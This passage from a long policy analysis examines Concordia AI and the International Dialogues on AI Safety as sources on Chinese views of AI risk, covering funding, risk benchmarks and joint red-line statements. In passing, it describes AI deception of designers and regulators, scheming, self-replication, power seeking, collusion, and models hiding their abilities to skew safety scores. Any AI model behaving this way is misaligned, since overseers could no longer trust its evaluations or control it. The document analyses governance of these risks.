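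It was easier to see who ran the meetings. An international committee that included Russell and Western scientists organised Pugwash, and American participants brought arguments that the Soviet government had not chosen and sometimes disliked. The China Reform Forum was a Chinese institution with its own message to promote. This difference is only a rough guide to how honest the discussions were, because a host with a message to promote can still run an honest meeting, and participants can deceive each other even when the host is neutral.

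Of the tests for an informative report, the two cases differ most on whether outsiders can check the claim. A Soviet physicist could assess the Americans' argument about missile defence without trusting them, by working out for himself how many extra missiles would overwhelm a given system. Zheng's foreign listeners had no comparable way to check what China would do once it was stronger.

Pugwash had the same weakness whenever participants discussed intentions. After the 1960 Moscow conference, Wiesner told the State Department that the Soviets were willing to work with Kennedy on a ban on nuclear tests. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, and during hearings in 1963 conservative senators accused the Soviet scientists of lying to him while their country was preparing the tests. That August the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning all but underground tests. Wiesner's sources would have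 seemed deceptive in 1961 but might have seemed well informed after the treaty.

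## Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works with both sides

Like the China Reform Forum, Concordia AI is a Chinese organisation that decides which foreigners to invite and what to tell them. But much of what it tells them concerns published rules and test results, which a sceptical listener can check, as a Soviet physicist could check the Americans' argument about missile defence.

### Origins and people

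Concordia's founder and chief executive, Brian Tse, moved between Chinese and Western institutions before starting it. In Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview from October 2025, Tse described starting work on AI about ten years earlier, at Tsinghua University in Beijing and on deep learning hardware. An interest in governance then led Tse to Britain and GovAI, a research group founded at Oxford. Tse also advised the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include large technology companies. Around 2019, Tse consulted for OpenAI on how to release early language models such as GPT-2, which the company published in stages because it feared misuse. A biography from SCAI, the Singapore government's AI conference, also lists an earlier career as an investment banker at J.P. Morgan.

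Back in Beijing, Tse worked with the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on one of the first sets of AI ethics principles from a Chinese institution. Tse founded Concordia, whose Chinese name is Anyuan, around the same time.

The United States later sanctioned the Beijing Academy, so work on an ethics document now looks like a link to a blacklisted body. A tie can therefore become a political risk years afterwards, though this one does not show that anyone directed Tse's later work.

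Kwan Yee Ng is a research affiliate at Oxford AIGI, an AI governance group at the university. Her work for Concordia has included contacts with the United Nations, government AI safety summits, and Track II dialogues. Concordia also publishes on LessWrong, an online forum where many Western AI safety researchers discuss their work.

Concordia has offices in Beijing and Singapore, according to GovAI. Its leaders' biographies don't include staff numbers, but a small team seems to produce its English newsletter. Gabriel Wagner wrote or co-wrote every signed post between May and October 2026, often with Erik Lindblad.

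### Money and official ties

Tse calls Concordia an "independent social enterprise", which usually means an organisation that puts a social aim ahead of profit but may still sell services. China's national law has no such category, and organisations that use the label register as companies or as some form of nonprofit. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the label alone what Concordia has to disclose.

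Concordia says that no government or political group funds it. In that statement, it doesn't disclose whether its money comes from Chinese donors, foreign foundations or companies that buy advice, or how much each contributes.

None of those sources would be easy to rely on. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) cites an essay by Nick Corvino, who wrote that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money" and that companies selling safety services depend on finding customers willing to pay. By law, foreign nonprofits must either register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, and money for a temporary project has to pass through the partner's bank account. Corvino thinks these conditions favour work inside established institutions, and most of China's leading safety research groups are indeed at universities.

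A Chinese developer that paid for advice, for example, would want its own models to be rated well. Someone who doesn't know who pays can't tell which claims to discount.

Concordia is more open about its official roles. Tse told Cognitive Revolution that Concordia takes part in national technical standards committees and advises government bodies. Tse said it has much in common with FAR.AI, the American safety nonprofit, but that this policy and standards work might be a difference. Tse also advises Shanghai's World AI Conference on governance and serves as an AI expert for the think tank of the China Association for Science and Technology, the official national body for scientists.

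These roles are compatible with Concordia's denial of any government affiliation, since governments everywhere consult outside experts. A smaller problem is that its newsletter, which explains new Chinese standards to foreigners, may cover standards that Concordia helped draft, and readers would want to know which ones.

### Carrying ideas in both directions

The newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, is Concordia's most regular service to Western readers. Issues from autumn 2026 covered the third version of a national AI safety framework, Chinese experts' draft AI laws, and the prospects for official talks after the summit between Xi and Trump. Concordia also publishes a longer annual report on the state of AI safety in China.

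Ng reaches a wider audience through her work on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which lists her alongside researchers from the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and the Carnegie Endowment. The report is a better check on Concordia's claims than Concordia's own publications, because its many contributors include people with no reason to accept a flattering account of China. Her involvement carries some risk for her in China, because a UK government body, the AI Security Institute, provides the report's secretariat.

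Concordia also brings Western researchers and their methods to China. Its main event is a forum at the World AI Conference, which has strong political backing. Premier Li Qiang opened the 2025 conference, as Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* noted, and President Xi attended for the first time in 2026. At the 2026 forum, Yoshua Bengio and the other speakers discussed the public release of powerful models, AI systems that improve themselves, and global governance. The forum brings Western speakers close to an audience that few foreign nonprofits could assemble in China, but Concordia could lose this platform if the conference's organisers turned against it.

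Concordia also holds smaller meetings outside China. In December 2024, it and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, which promotes the testing of AI systems, brought together more than 20 specialists from more than six countries to look for common ground on safety testing. Concordia published a summary without attributing remarks to individuals, and warned that participants did not necessarily endorse all of it. Readers can therefore learn which ideas were discussed, but not whether the Chinese participants held them.

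Concordia AI's most substantial import from the West is the idea behind the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which it wrote with Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. Western companies had already begun publishing such documents, in which a developer says in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous and what it will do if a model acquires them. Cognitive Revolution describes the framework as China's first comprehensive one for severe risks from general-purpose AI. According to AI45Lab's *Publications*, a list from the laboratory's safety researchers, it covers the whole process, from identifying risks and setting thresholds to testing models, reducing the danger and assigning responsibility.

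A companion technical report, to which Concordia's staff contributed, applied the framework to more than 20 models. It covered seven dangers:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons
- persuasion and manipulation
- deception and scheming by the model
- AI research that escapes human control
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

For these it proposed preliminary red lines, and yellow lines that give warning before a model reaches them.

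A safety researcher at a Western company would find the list familiar. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, has added a Chinese slogan, the "45-degree line", meaning that a model's safety should rise as fast as its capability. The framework is good evidence that an important Chinese laboratory takes these dangers seriously enough to write down thresholds and test for them. It is much weaker evidence about other Chinese developers, because a document by one laboratory and one private organisation does not bind them.

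### The Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform

In 2025 Concordia began to publish its own comparisons of the most advanced models. Developers' assessments of their own models are hard to compare and lack independent checks, while outside researchers tend to test a model only once. Concordia intended its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform to provide regular results from the same tests. The platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It assessed four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts in ways its operators cannot direct or stop.

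The platform gives each model a capability score and a safety score. The capability score reflects how well the model performs potentially dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a computer system. The safety score reflects how well its safeguards work, for example whether it refuses harmful requests. A Risk Index then gives a single figure for each area. Concordia's summary of the report, *10 key insights*, gives no formula for the index and refers readers to the full report for details.

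The summary defines a "Risk Pareto Frontier" as the set of models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. If model A scores 80 for capability and 60 for safety, and model B scores 75 and 65, B is not on the frontier because A is both more capable and less safe. A third model that scored 70 and 50 would be on it because neither of the others is less safe. Most models on the frontier were reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. They were far more capable than other models but about as safe.

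The scores come from existing tests, mostly ones that other researchers had published. These were some of the results in the first report:

| Test | What it measures | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge useful for cyberattacks | Best score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year |
| CyberSecEval2-VulnerabilityExploit | Exploiting software flaws | Best score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 |
| CyBench | Solving hacking-contest problems | Best score rose from 25.0 to 40.0 |
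| BioLP-Bench | Correcting laboratory procedures | Four models beat human experts |
| LAB-Bench-SeqQA | Understanding DNA and protein sequences | Best model scored 71.5, against 79 for humans |
| SOSBench-Bio | Refusing harmful biological requests | 15% of models refused over 80%; 35% refused under 20% |
| SOSBench-Chem | Refusing harmful chemical requests | 30% of models refused over 80%; 25% refused under 40% |
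| StrongReject | Resisting 31 ways of tricking a model into giving harmful help | 40% of models scored above 80; 20% scored below 60 |
| MASK | Honesty | Four models scored above 80; 30% scored below 50 |

The summary's main finding was that risks had risen sharply. In one year the highest Risk Index rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. Each index is a running maximum, so one badly protected model can raise it, but safer models released later cannot lower it. The increases therefore show how bad the worst models had become, but not how the typical model had changed.

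The differences between developers are more useful for judging Concordia. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had low risk scores in every area. Three Chinese families, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax, became riskier at first, but the summary reports later improvement in every area except loss of control. Biological risk rose steeply for Hunyuan, from the Chinese company Tencent, and loss-of-control risk rose sharply for the Grok models from the American company xAI.

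Concordia AI wrote in the headline of its report for the first quarter of 2026, released that May, that risk trends were "splitting apart". Safeguards against misuse, which are supposed to stop people from getting dangerous help, had improved. Safety against loss of control, which concerns how the model itself behaves, had stagnated. In the 2025 report, Concordia had treated honesty as an early warning of loss of control, because a dishonest model may misrepresent what it can do or intends to do. Stagnation in honesty would also be a problem for the platform, since a model that hides its abilities can make the other scores too low.

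In July 2026 Concordia launched a second version of the platform at the World AI Conference. By then the platform covered 47 models and had added manipulation as a fifth area. Concordia announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Any new tests or change of scale in the second version could have raised the indices even if the models had not changed.

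### How much Concordia's criticism reveals

The platform's main strength is that outsiders can check its results. Anyone with access to the models can run most of the same tests, and one outside group has reached a similar ranking by its own methods. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI studies how easily people can trick models into giving harmful help. He found OpenAI's and Anthropic's models hardest to trick, Google's and xAI's easier and Chinese models easier still, according to the Cognitive Revolution episode *Nathan Goes to China*, an account of a two-week visit in July 2026. Anthropic sponsored the episode, so its praise for Anthropic should be treated with some caution, but the sponsorship does not affect the agreement between Concordia and FAR.AI.

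Concordia's results were also unwelcome to companies it might want to work with. It singled out Hunyuan and published in English a comparison that put Chinese models behind those of the two leading American companies. An organisation that only wanted to make China look safe would not have done this. In terms of the earlier invented example, these results suggest that Concordia's rate of false reassurance, *F*, is well below 100%.

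They are weaker evidence of whether Concordia would publish something that could lose it official goodwill. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, observed that Concordia publishes the rankings openly in Chinese and English "without apparent difficulty". Labenz counted this in China's favour, perhaps rightly, but if publishing causes no difficulty, Concordia sacrifices little by doing it. Labenz also found that Chinese researchers hardly dispute that safety in their country lags behind capability. President Xi told the 2026 conference that safeguards against loss of control must improve as AI advances, so a finding that such safety has stagnated supports his argument.

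One of Concordia's 2025 results was that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were generally about as safe as models that companies keep on their own servers. This happened to suit Chinese developers, since several of the leading ones release their models this way. Testing a model as its developer released it cannot settle whether open-weight models are as safe, because a user who has downloaded a model can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Labenz noticed that Americans ask what the worst user could do with a downloaded model, while Chinese regulators concentrate on the services that companies build with it. Concordia has still addressed the subject, and in September 2026 its newsletter ran a long article on whether China's release of its best models was safe.

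Concordia's advisory work is a further reason to treat its rankings with care. Tse has said that it helps leading AI laboratories and companies write safety frameworks and adopt better practices. An organisation that both advises and grades developers has a reason to be lenient with those it advises. If Concordia listed the developers it advises beside its rankings, readers could look for favouritism.

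The newsletter's criticisms of Chinese policy pass a different part of the test. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that AI safety had attracted little political attention at the World Internet Conference, a large annual event in China, and that a major state-affiliated think tank had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low governance priority because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term. The same think tank had tested AI coding models and found that most had inadequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

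Including the ranking counts in favour of Concordia's honesty towards its readers, because an editor who wanted Americans to believe that Beijing shared their fears would have left it out. It is weak evidence of Concordia's independence from the state, because a state-affiliated body had already published both the ranking and the results on coding models. The remark about the conference was a little bolder, since it was the newsletter's own judgment. Stronger evidence of independence would be a criticism that Chinese officials had not already made and would not want published, such as a claim that regulators had ignored a dangerous model or that a ministry had suppressed a test result.

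### The American visit of autumn 2026

On the trip that included the meeting at OpenAI's headquarters, Concordia's staff also met technology companies in New York and Washington, attended an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley and took part in events around the United Nations General Assembly, according to Maxwell. Google DeepMind has joined discussions that Concordia hosted. Anthropic did not answer Politico's questions.

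Tse and Ng told the press that the talks had covered Chinese AI research, safety concerns and a possible internationally coordinated slowdown in the development of ever more powerful systems. Concordia's newsletter had not reported on the trip by 24 November, so the public had to rely on journalists for an account. As the Geneva talks showed, closed meetings attract suspicion when the press is the first to describe them. Concordia could have published a list of its meetings without revealing what anyone said there.

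The Americans' two questions to Ng required very different kinds of knowledge. Concordia can offer evidence on how worried Chinese companies and researchers are. It works with some of them, tests their models and follows their decisions, publishing reports that listeners can check. In October, for instance, its newsletter covered a new safety department at ByteDance and Moonshot AI's steps to make its Kimi model less useful for cyberattacks.

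The other question, about a mutual slowdown, was harder because only China's leaders could commit to one, and they might not know whether they would until they saw an actual American offer. Tse has described technology and policy circles in Chinese cities as "quite intertwined", so Concordia may hear more about official thinking than an American nonprofit would about the White House's. What it hears could still be wrong, or be what officials want foreigners to believe. Maxwell's article gives Ng's account of the questions but not her answers. A careful answer would have separated what Chinese researchers want from what their government would do.

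The article's opening sentence linked the visit to a Trump administration proposal that would require American companies to disclose their use of Chinese AI models, though Maxwell did not accuse Concordia of anything. About a third of the article concerned the visit. The rest covered an agreement with allies to protect AI supply chains from China, a congressional investigation into American companies' use of Chinese AI, a data breach at a software company, a series of technology outages and malicious code on websites. The article did not connect Concordia to any of these, and it quoted the secretary of state as seeing no sign that the outages were malicious. A hurried reader could still see the visitors as another Chinese security problem, which is a political risk for the employees who attended the briefing, even if everything they discussed was public.

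### Reasons for doubt, and the replies

Critics have good reason to say that Concordia depends on official tolerance. It could lose its forum, its committee seats and its work with a state-backed laboratory if officials withdrew their approval, so it would know which subjects to avoid without being told. According to EconoTimes, a 2023 amendment to China's Charity Law added a statement that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party. Even if that law does not apply to Concordia directly, it indicates what the authorities expect of organisations that claim to serve the public.

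Concordia's defenders can reply that nobody could do this work in China without such tolerance. An exile group would be free to criticise Beijing but would have no seat on the committees. Concordia's dependence on this tolerance also gives little reason to doubt its report that a model refused a request in a test, but much more reason to doubt its report of what officials intend.

Concordia's choice of topics is harder to assess because an omission leaves no text to check. The headlines and summaries of its newsletter from May to October 2026 mention cyberattacks, biological risks, loss of control and employment. None mentions censorship, surveillance of Chinese citizens or military uses of AI. A reader who knew China's AI policy only from these headlines would have an incomplete and probably too favourable picture of it. Concordia can answer that its subject is severe risk from advanced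 AI, and that Western organisations with the same focus also write little about surveillance. It also has not entirely hidden the political side of Chinese regulation, since its staff explained in a 2024 report that China's first generative AI standard mostly regulates content.

The narrow focus is defensible for a specialist organisation, but it limits what listeners should infer. A government can sincerely worry about an AI-assisted pandemic and still use AI to watch dissidents. Evidence of that worry is little help to Americans in judging whether they could trust the government in other matters, such as not running a secret military programme in breach of an agreed slowdown.

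Concordia also has an interest in Americans believing that China takes AI safety seriously. If they became convinced that China was reckless and would remain so, much of the reason for inviting Concordia to San Francisco would disappear. In a Time magazine opinion article, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, Tse attacked the argument that America need not bother with AI safety because China does not care about it. The introduction to *The State of AI Safety in China*, a Carnegie Council podcast on which Ng and Tse appeared in May 2024, said that AI safety was much more advanced in China than people generally appreciated and that international coordination was therefore "quite possible".

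Tse's interest in the conclusion does not make it false, and the article responded to a claim that many Americans make. Labenz went to China partly to examine the same claim, paid for the trip and ended up broadly agreeing with Tse. But Labenz also reported that Chinese safeguards were weaker than the best American ones, and that Chinese companies had not published risk frameworks they had promised in 2024.

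Labenz is only partly an independent source, because the podcast relied heavily on Concordia's data for the safety rankings and the growth of Chinese research. EconoTimes also took its count of Chinese safety papers from Concordia. Someone who reads a newsletter, listens to a podcast and then sees a news article may believe that three independent sources agree, when all three draw on Concordia's database. The risk is greater because so few organisations publish this kind of information in English. This makes FAR.AI's separate tests valuable, and a second count of Chinese safety papers by a group with no stake in the result would also help.

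None of this is evidence that Concordia is a covert agent, because the doubts all come from roles and opinions that Concordia or its leaders have made public. Maxwell's article mentions no American or Chinese official who accuses Concordia by name, but it is a short piece relaying another outlet's reporting, so it doesn't show that none has.

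## Joint statements by scientists: the International Dialogues on AI Safety and the Singapore Consensus

Besides Concordia, joint statements are a source on what some Chinese scientists think about AI risk. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have produced five since October 2023, one at each meeting. The statements show what the signatories called for, but not how hard they argued over each text or whether they expected anyone to act on it.

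### Who runs the dialogues and who pays

Four computer scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and two professors at Tsinghua University, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Zhang was once president of the Chinese internet company Baidu.

The Safe AI Forum, a US nonprofit founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The forum began as a project of FAR.AI, which handled its finances, and became independent in 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). Heide previously researched Chinese technology policy at two consultancies and the Mercator Institute for China Studies, according to SCAI's *Fynn Heide* (2025).

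The Forum takes no money from companies that develop AI, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the dialogues. A summary in Open Philanthropy's *University of Michigan Scalable Oversight Research* mentions two more grants to the Forum, totaling $1,167,513, for work on AI policy. These records don't cover what Chinese co-hosts contributed to the meetings in Beijing and Shanghai. The Forum has a reason to present every meeting as a success, because foundations pay for scientists to reach agreement.

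IDAIS describes its participants as leading scientists but publishes no rule for choosing them. The lists of signatories suggest a small core group with changing guests. Seven people signed all of the first four statements: the four convenors, the law professor Gillian Hadfield, Heide, and FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave. Four of the 19 people who signed in England worked at Chinese institutions, and 15 of the 32 who signed in Shanghai were based in China.

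Some of the Chinese guests were close to the state. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements. IDAIS lists her without an affiliation, as it does several Western signatories, so a foreign reader might not realise that she was a senior diplomat.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who attended the Beijing meeting, described "remarkable agreement" about AI safety, according to Silicon UK. Organisers who invite people already worried about AI should expect them to agree, so his remark is weak evidence about how many Chinese scientists are worried. It is good evidence, though, that worried scientists in both countries fear similar things.

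### How the meetings work

Heide also co-wrote *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organisers that describes such events as a promising way to reduce large-scale risks from advanced AI. Guest, Aird and Heide based their advice on comparable past events, research on Track II diplomacy and their own experience. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that Open Philanthropy also funds, published the guide on 31 October 2023, the same day that Russell's research centre announced the first IDAIS statement and named Heide as the press contact. The guide is therefore informed advice from people who favour dialogues, not an outside judgment on whether they work.

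In Beijing and Venice, the scientists first discussed the risks among themselves and agreed on a statement. On the second day they presented it to officials, executives or former heads of state. This order helps the statement's credibility, because officials who arrive after the drafting are not there to bargain over the wording. They may still influence the text beforehand, since a scientist who depends on a ministry can guess what it would dislike.

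Such meetings could also help spread the dangerous AI abilities they discuss. A researcher who explains how to test whether a model can break into computers may reveal how to make it better at doing so. The risk grows when competitors attend. The Beijing signatories included the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai. Organisers can reduce the risk by agreeing on the agenda in advance, keeping to published research and leaving out details of how companies train or attack models. IDAIS does not say on its website which of these precautions it takes. Outsiders can inspect a published statement, but they cannot check what participants said in private.

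### From a general warning to red lines

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories of the first four statements and names the hosts in Venice and Shanghai. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), an announcement by Russell's research centre, CHAI, names the partners in England, and *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) names the Beijing hosts. The London details come from a Chinese account, Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

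| Meeting | Hosts and partners | Notable signatories or participants | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Russell's centre at Berkeley, FAR.AI, Ditchley Foundation | The four convenors, Max Tegmark, Zeng Yi | Registration, audits and safety research |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI | Geoffrey Hinton, Fu Ying, Xue Lan | Five red lines |
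| Venice, September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | Hinton, Mary Robinson, Sam Bowman | Emergency plans, safety cases and verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Hinton, Dan Hendrycks, Brian Tse | Deception and loss of control |
| London, April 2026 | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | The four convenors | AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

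The scientists met in England shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. CHAI published their statement in both languages. The scientists wanted governments to require registration of models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and to require independent audits of those models' developers. They also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They said any system that crossed a "clear red line" should be shut down at once, along with all its copies, but they did not define the lines.

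The Beijing meeting, whose Chinese co-host the United States later sanctioned, supplied the definitions. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five:

- Autonomous replication or improvement: no AI system may have the ability to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers exact copies and new systems of similar or greater abilities.
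- Power seeking: no AI system may act "to unduly increase its power and influence".
- Assisting weapon development: no AI system may "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", or breach the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- Cyberattacks: no AI system may have the ability to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
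- Deception: no AI system may have the ability to make its designers or regulators consistently misunderstand how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

Several of these lines depend on judgment, so two honest inspectors could disagree about whether a system had gained influence "unduly" or had helped a weapon designer "substantially". The signatories knew the lines needed tests, and wanted scientists to develop those tests before any system came close to crossing a line. They put the burden of proof on developers. To enforce the lines, they proposed that governments register large training runs, and that countries whose rules failed an international audit lose access to global markets.

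In Venice the scientists turned to enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) makes three proposals:

- Emergency Preparedness Agreements and Institutions, through which national AI safety authorities would meet, work together and commit to model registration and disclosures, incident reporting, tripwires and contingency plans.
- A Safety Assurance Framework, which would require developers to make a high-confidence safety case before deploying a model whose capabilities exceed set thresholds. Independent auditors would check these assurances, and monitoring would continue after deployment.
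- Independent Global AI Safety and Verification Research, to develop ways for states to check safety claims by developers and potentially by other states. Many governments and philanthropists would pay for it.

A tripwire is a warning sign that sets off a response agreed beforehand. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The Venice signatories wanted safety cases to be quantitative and strong enough to convince the scientific community. For the most capable models, they suggested that governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before a developer continued training.

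Futurism called the Venice statement "relatively vague" about the risks. The signatories had mostly referred readers back to the red lines from the Beijing statement, and *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in Noema, the magazine of the co-host Berggruen Institute, added a summary of them in brackets. The Venice statement also softened the earlier call for developers to spend a third of their research budgets on safety, proposing instead funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research.

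The Shanghai meeting dealt with systems that deceive people and escape their control. The signatories wrote that some existing systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' safety efforts. They called for safety assurances from developers, red lines that other countries could verify, and research on systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* observed that earlier statements had placed such dangers mostly in the future. Concordia was not a neutral observer, because its chief executive, Tse, took part in the meeting and signed the statement.

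### The turn to cyberattacks and biology

In the statement from the London meeting, held at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026, loss of control had moved to the end, and most of the text concerned people using AI to attack computers or make pathogens. The signatories predicted that "non-state actors with minimal capacity" would gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year. They wrote that the most advanced systems could already find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. They also wrote that in two years these systems had gone from scoring well below experts with doctorates to outperforming them on biology tasks such as laboratory troubleshooting.

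They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. Their main demand on cyberattacks was that governments and developers set thresholds above which a model would need testing before release and might be delayed. They wanted these rules in a legal compact, not only in voluntary promises. Trusted defenders would get early access to fix weaknesses. For biology, they asked governments to require DNA manufacturers to screen their orders, and asked developers of open-weight models to remove dangerous biological material from the training data.

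This change of subject made the statement more practical, because a hospital can repair its software without settling whether a future AI might seek power. The prediction about cyberattacks also has a deadline of April 2027, so readers will be able to check whether it was right. However, the signatories did not use the term "red line" or say whether any system had crossed the Beijing lines. A system that could carry out damaging attacks on its own would cross one of them. An explicit finding either way would have shown whether the lines were precise enough to apply.

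The change may also have made agreement easier. Both governments want to stop criminals from shutting down power grids, but an argument about which country's companies are racing recklessly would divide the participants.

The English and Chinese versions of the statements do not always match. In England, the signatories wrote in English that AI "may" pose an existential risk in the coming decades, but the Chinese text uses *jiang*, "will". The English version of the London statement refers to trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake, while the official Chinese translation refers to hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. These differences look like errors, since they don't consistently favour either side. But another difference in the London text could matter in a negotiation. The English footnote defines non-state actors as individuals, criminal groups and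 other non-governmental entities, while the Chinese one defines them as actors without government authorisation. A private company that hacks on a government's orders fits the English definition but not the Chinese one.

### Subjects missing from the statements

The statements from England, Beijing, Venice and London contain no position on US restrictions on chip sales to China, governments' use of AI to watch their citizens, or AI in ordinary warfare, though they touch on each subject in politically safer ways.

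The statements treat chips and computing power as things to measure. The statement from England proposed monitoring large data centres, the Beijing one proposed registering training runs by the amount of computing they use, and the Venice one mentioned mechanisms on chips that could help verify an agreement. None takes a position on whether one country may deny chips to another. The Beijing signatories wanted to stop the spread of "the most dangerous technologies" while keeping broad access to AI's benefits, which an American official could read as support for export controls and a Chinese official as criticism of them.

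The London signatories asked developers to check the identity of people who use the most dangerous models and to watch for misuse, with "appropriate safeguards" for users' privacy. A government that already watches dissidents could use the same records against them, and the signatories did not say in the text what would prevent this. The five Beijing red lines cover weapons of mass destruction, but a military drone that chose its own targets could comply with all of them. The London statement's focus on non-state actors also leaves out hacking by states, although Washington and Beijing regularly accuse each other of it.

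The best evidence that the scientists left out these subjects on purpose is their request in the Venice statement that states treat AI safety as an area of cooperation "distinct from broader geostrategic competition". A Chinese scientist who endorsed chip controls would be supporting an American policy aimed at China, and one who criticized Chinese surveillance would take a serious political risk. An American who condemned the controls could face trouble in Washington. The same people could probably not have signed a statement that settled any of these questions.

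But some subjects are probably missing because the signatories don't work on them. Many Western researchers who study loss of control write little about surveillance or drones even when no Chinese colleague is involved.

Because the scientists' statements leave out chips, they are easier to agree on than to act on. A slowdown in AI development would need a rule about computing power, and the Chinese foreign ministry's hostile reply to Amodei's proposal concerned the kind of bargain that the scientists had avoided. Their statements can help the two governments agree on how to test a dangerous model, but are little help in settling what each government would have to give up.

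### Whether governments used the statements

After the Venice meeting, Ya-Qin Zhang claimed that "many governments", including China's, had used the statements as a "critical and credible source" for policy. The claim appears in the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, which gives no law or regulation as an example. Zhang knows Chinese policy circles far better than most foreigners do, but he is one of the four convenors and gains from the dialogues' success.

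There is good evidence that the statements reached Chinese officials. On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented the red lines to senior officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee of the AI company 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, another announcement by the organisers. A press report quoted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* described the officials' presence as tacit endorsement of the meeting and its results.

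In Shanghai, the scientists again presented their statement to officials. On 24 July 2025, during the dialogue, Hinton also met Chen Jining, the city's party secretary and a member of the Politburo. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025), Chen called AI a strategic priority for the city's development and encouraged the experts to cooperate more deeply. Concordia AI noted that the official accounts of Hinton's meetings did not reveal which risks he had discussed.

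It is harder to find a policy that the statements changed. Chinese institutions took up similar ideas. For instance, the risk framework by Concordia and Shanghai AI Laboratory covers many of the same dangers as the Beijing lines, and its yellow lines resemble the early-warning thresholds in the Venice statement. But the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, had proposed yellow and red lines in July 2024, two months before the Venice meeting, and two of his researchers signed the Venice statement, so the idea of early warnings may have come from the laboratory. In any case, neither Concordia nor the laboratory is a government, and their framework is not a regulation.

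A closer test came in July 2025, when two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, signed the Shanghai statement. The academy's updated safety commitments for Chinese companies, released days later, included a promise to prevent risks in "frontier fields" but did not define those risks or set any red lines. The academy had probably prepared the text before the meeting, so this is weak evidence against Zhang. It does show that having staff sign a statement is not enough to get its specific demands into an institution's rules.

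The official Chinese position moved nearer to the scientists' concerns in 2026. The chair's statement from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) in July warned that advanced AI could threaten finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport, and asked leading companies to give their models the necessary guardrails. Three months earlier, the London signatories had warned of attacks on the electrical grid, financial markets and air traffic control. However, anyone who followed the news about Mythos had reason to reach the same conclusion. This request to companies is also much weaker than the legal compact the scientists wanted.

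Other institutions have been more willing to acknowledge a link. The World Economic Forum (2025) described the Beijing statement as an earlier version of its own proposal for behavioural red lines, but it isn't a government either. The Carnegie Endowment argued that the creation of CnAISDA showed how AI safety ideas from abroad can spread into a different political system. This is consistent with Zhang's claim, though Carnegie was describing a wider movement of ideas and its president had signed the Venice statement. The evidence supports a weaker claim than Zhang's, that Chinese officials heard the scientists' proposals and did not discourage them. Proving that the statements shaped policy would require evidence such as a draft regulation that changed after a meeting, or an official's account of why it changed.

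### What a signature costs

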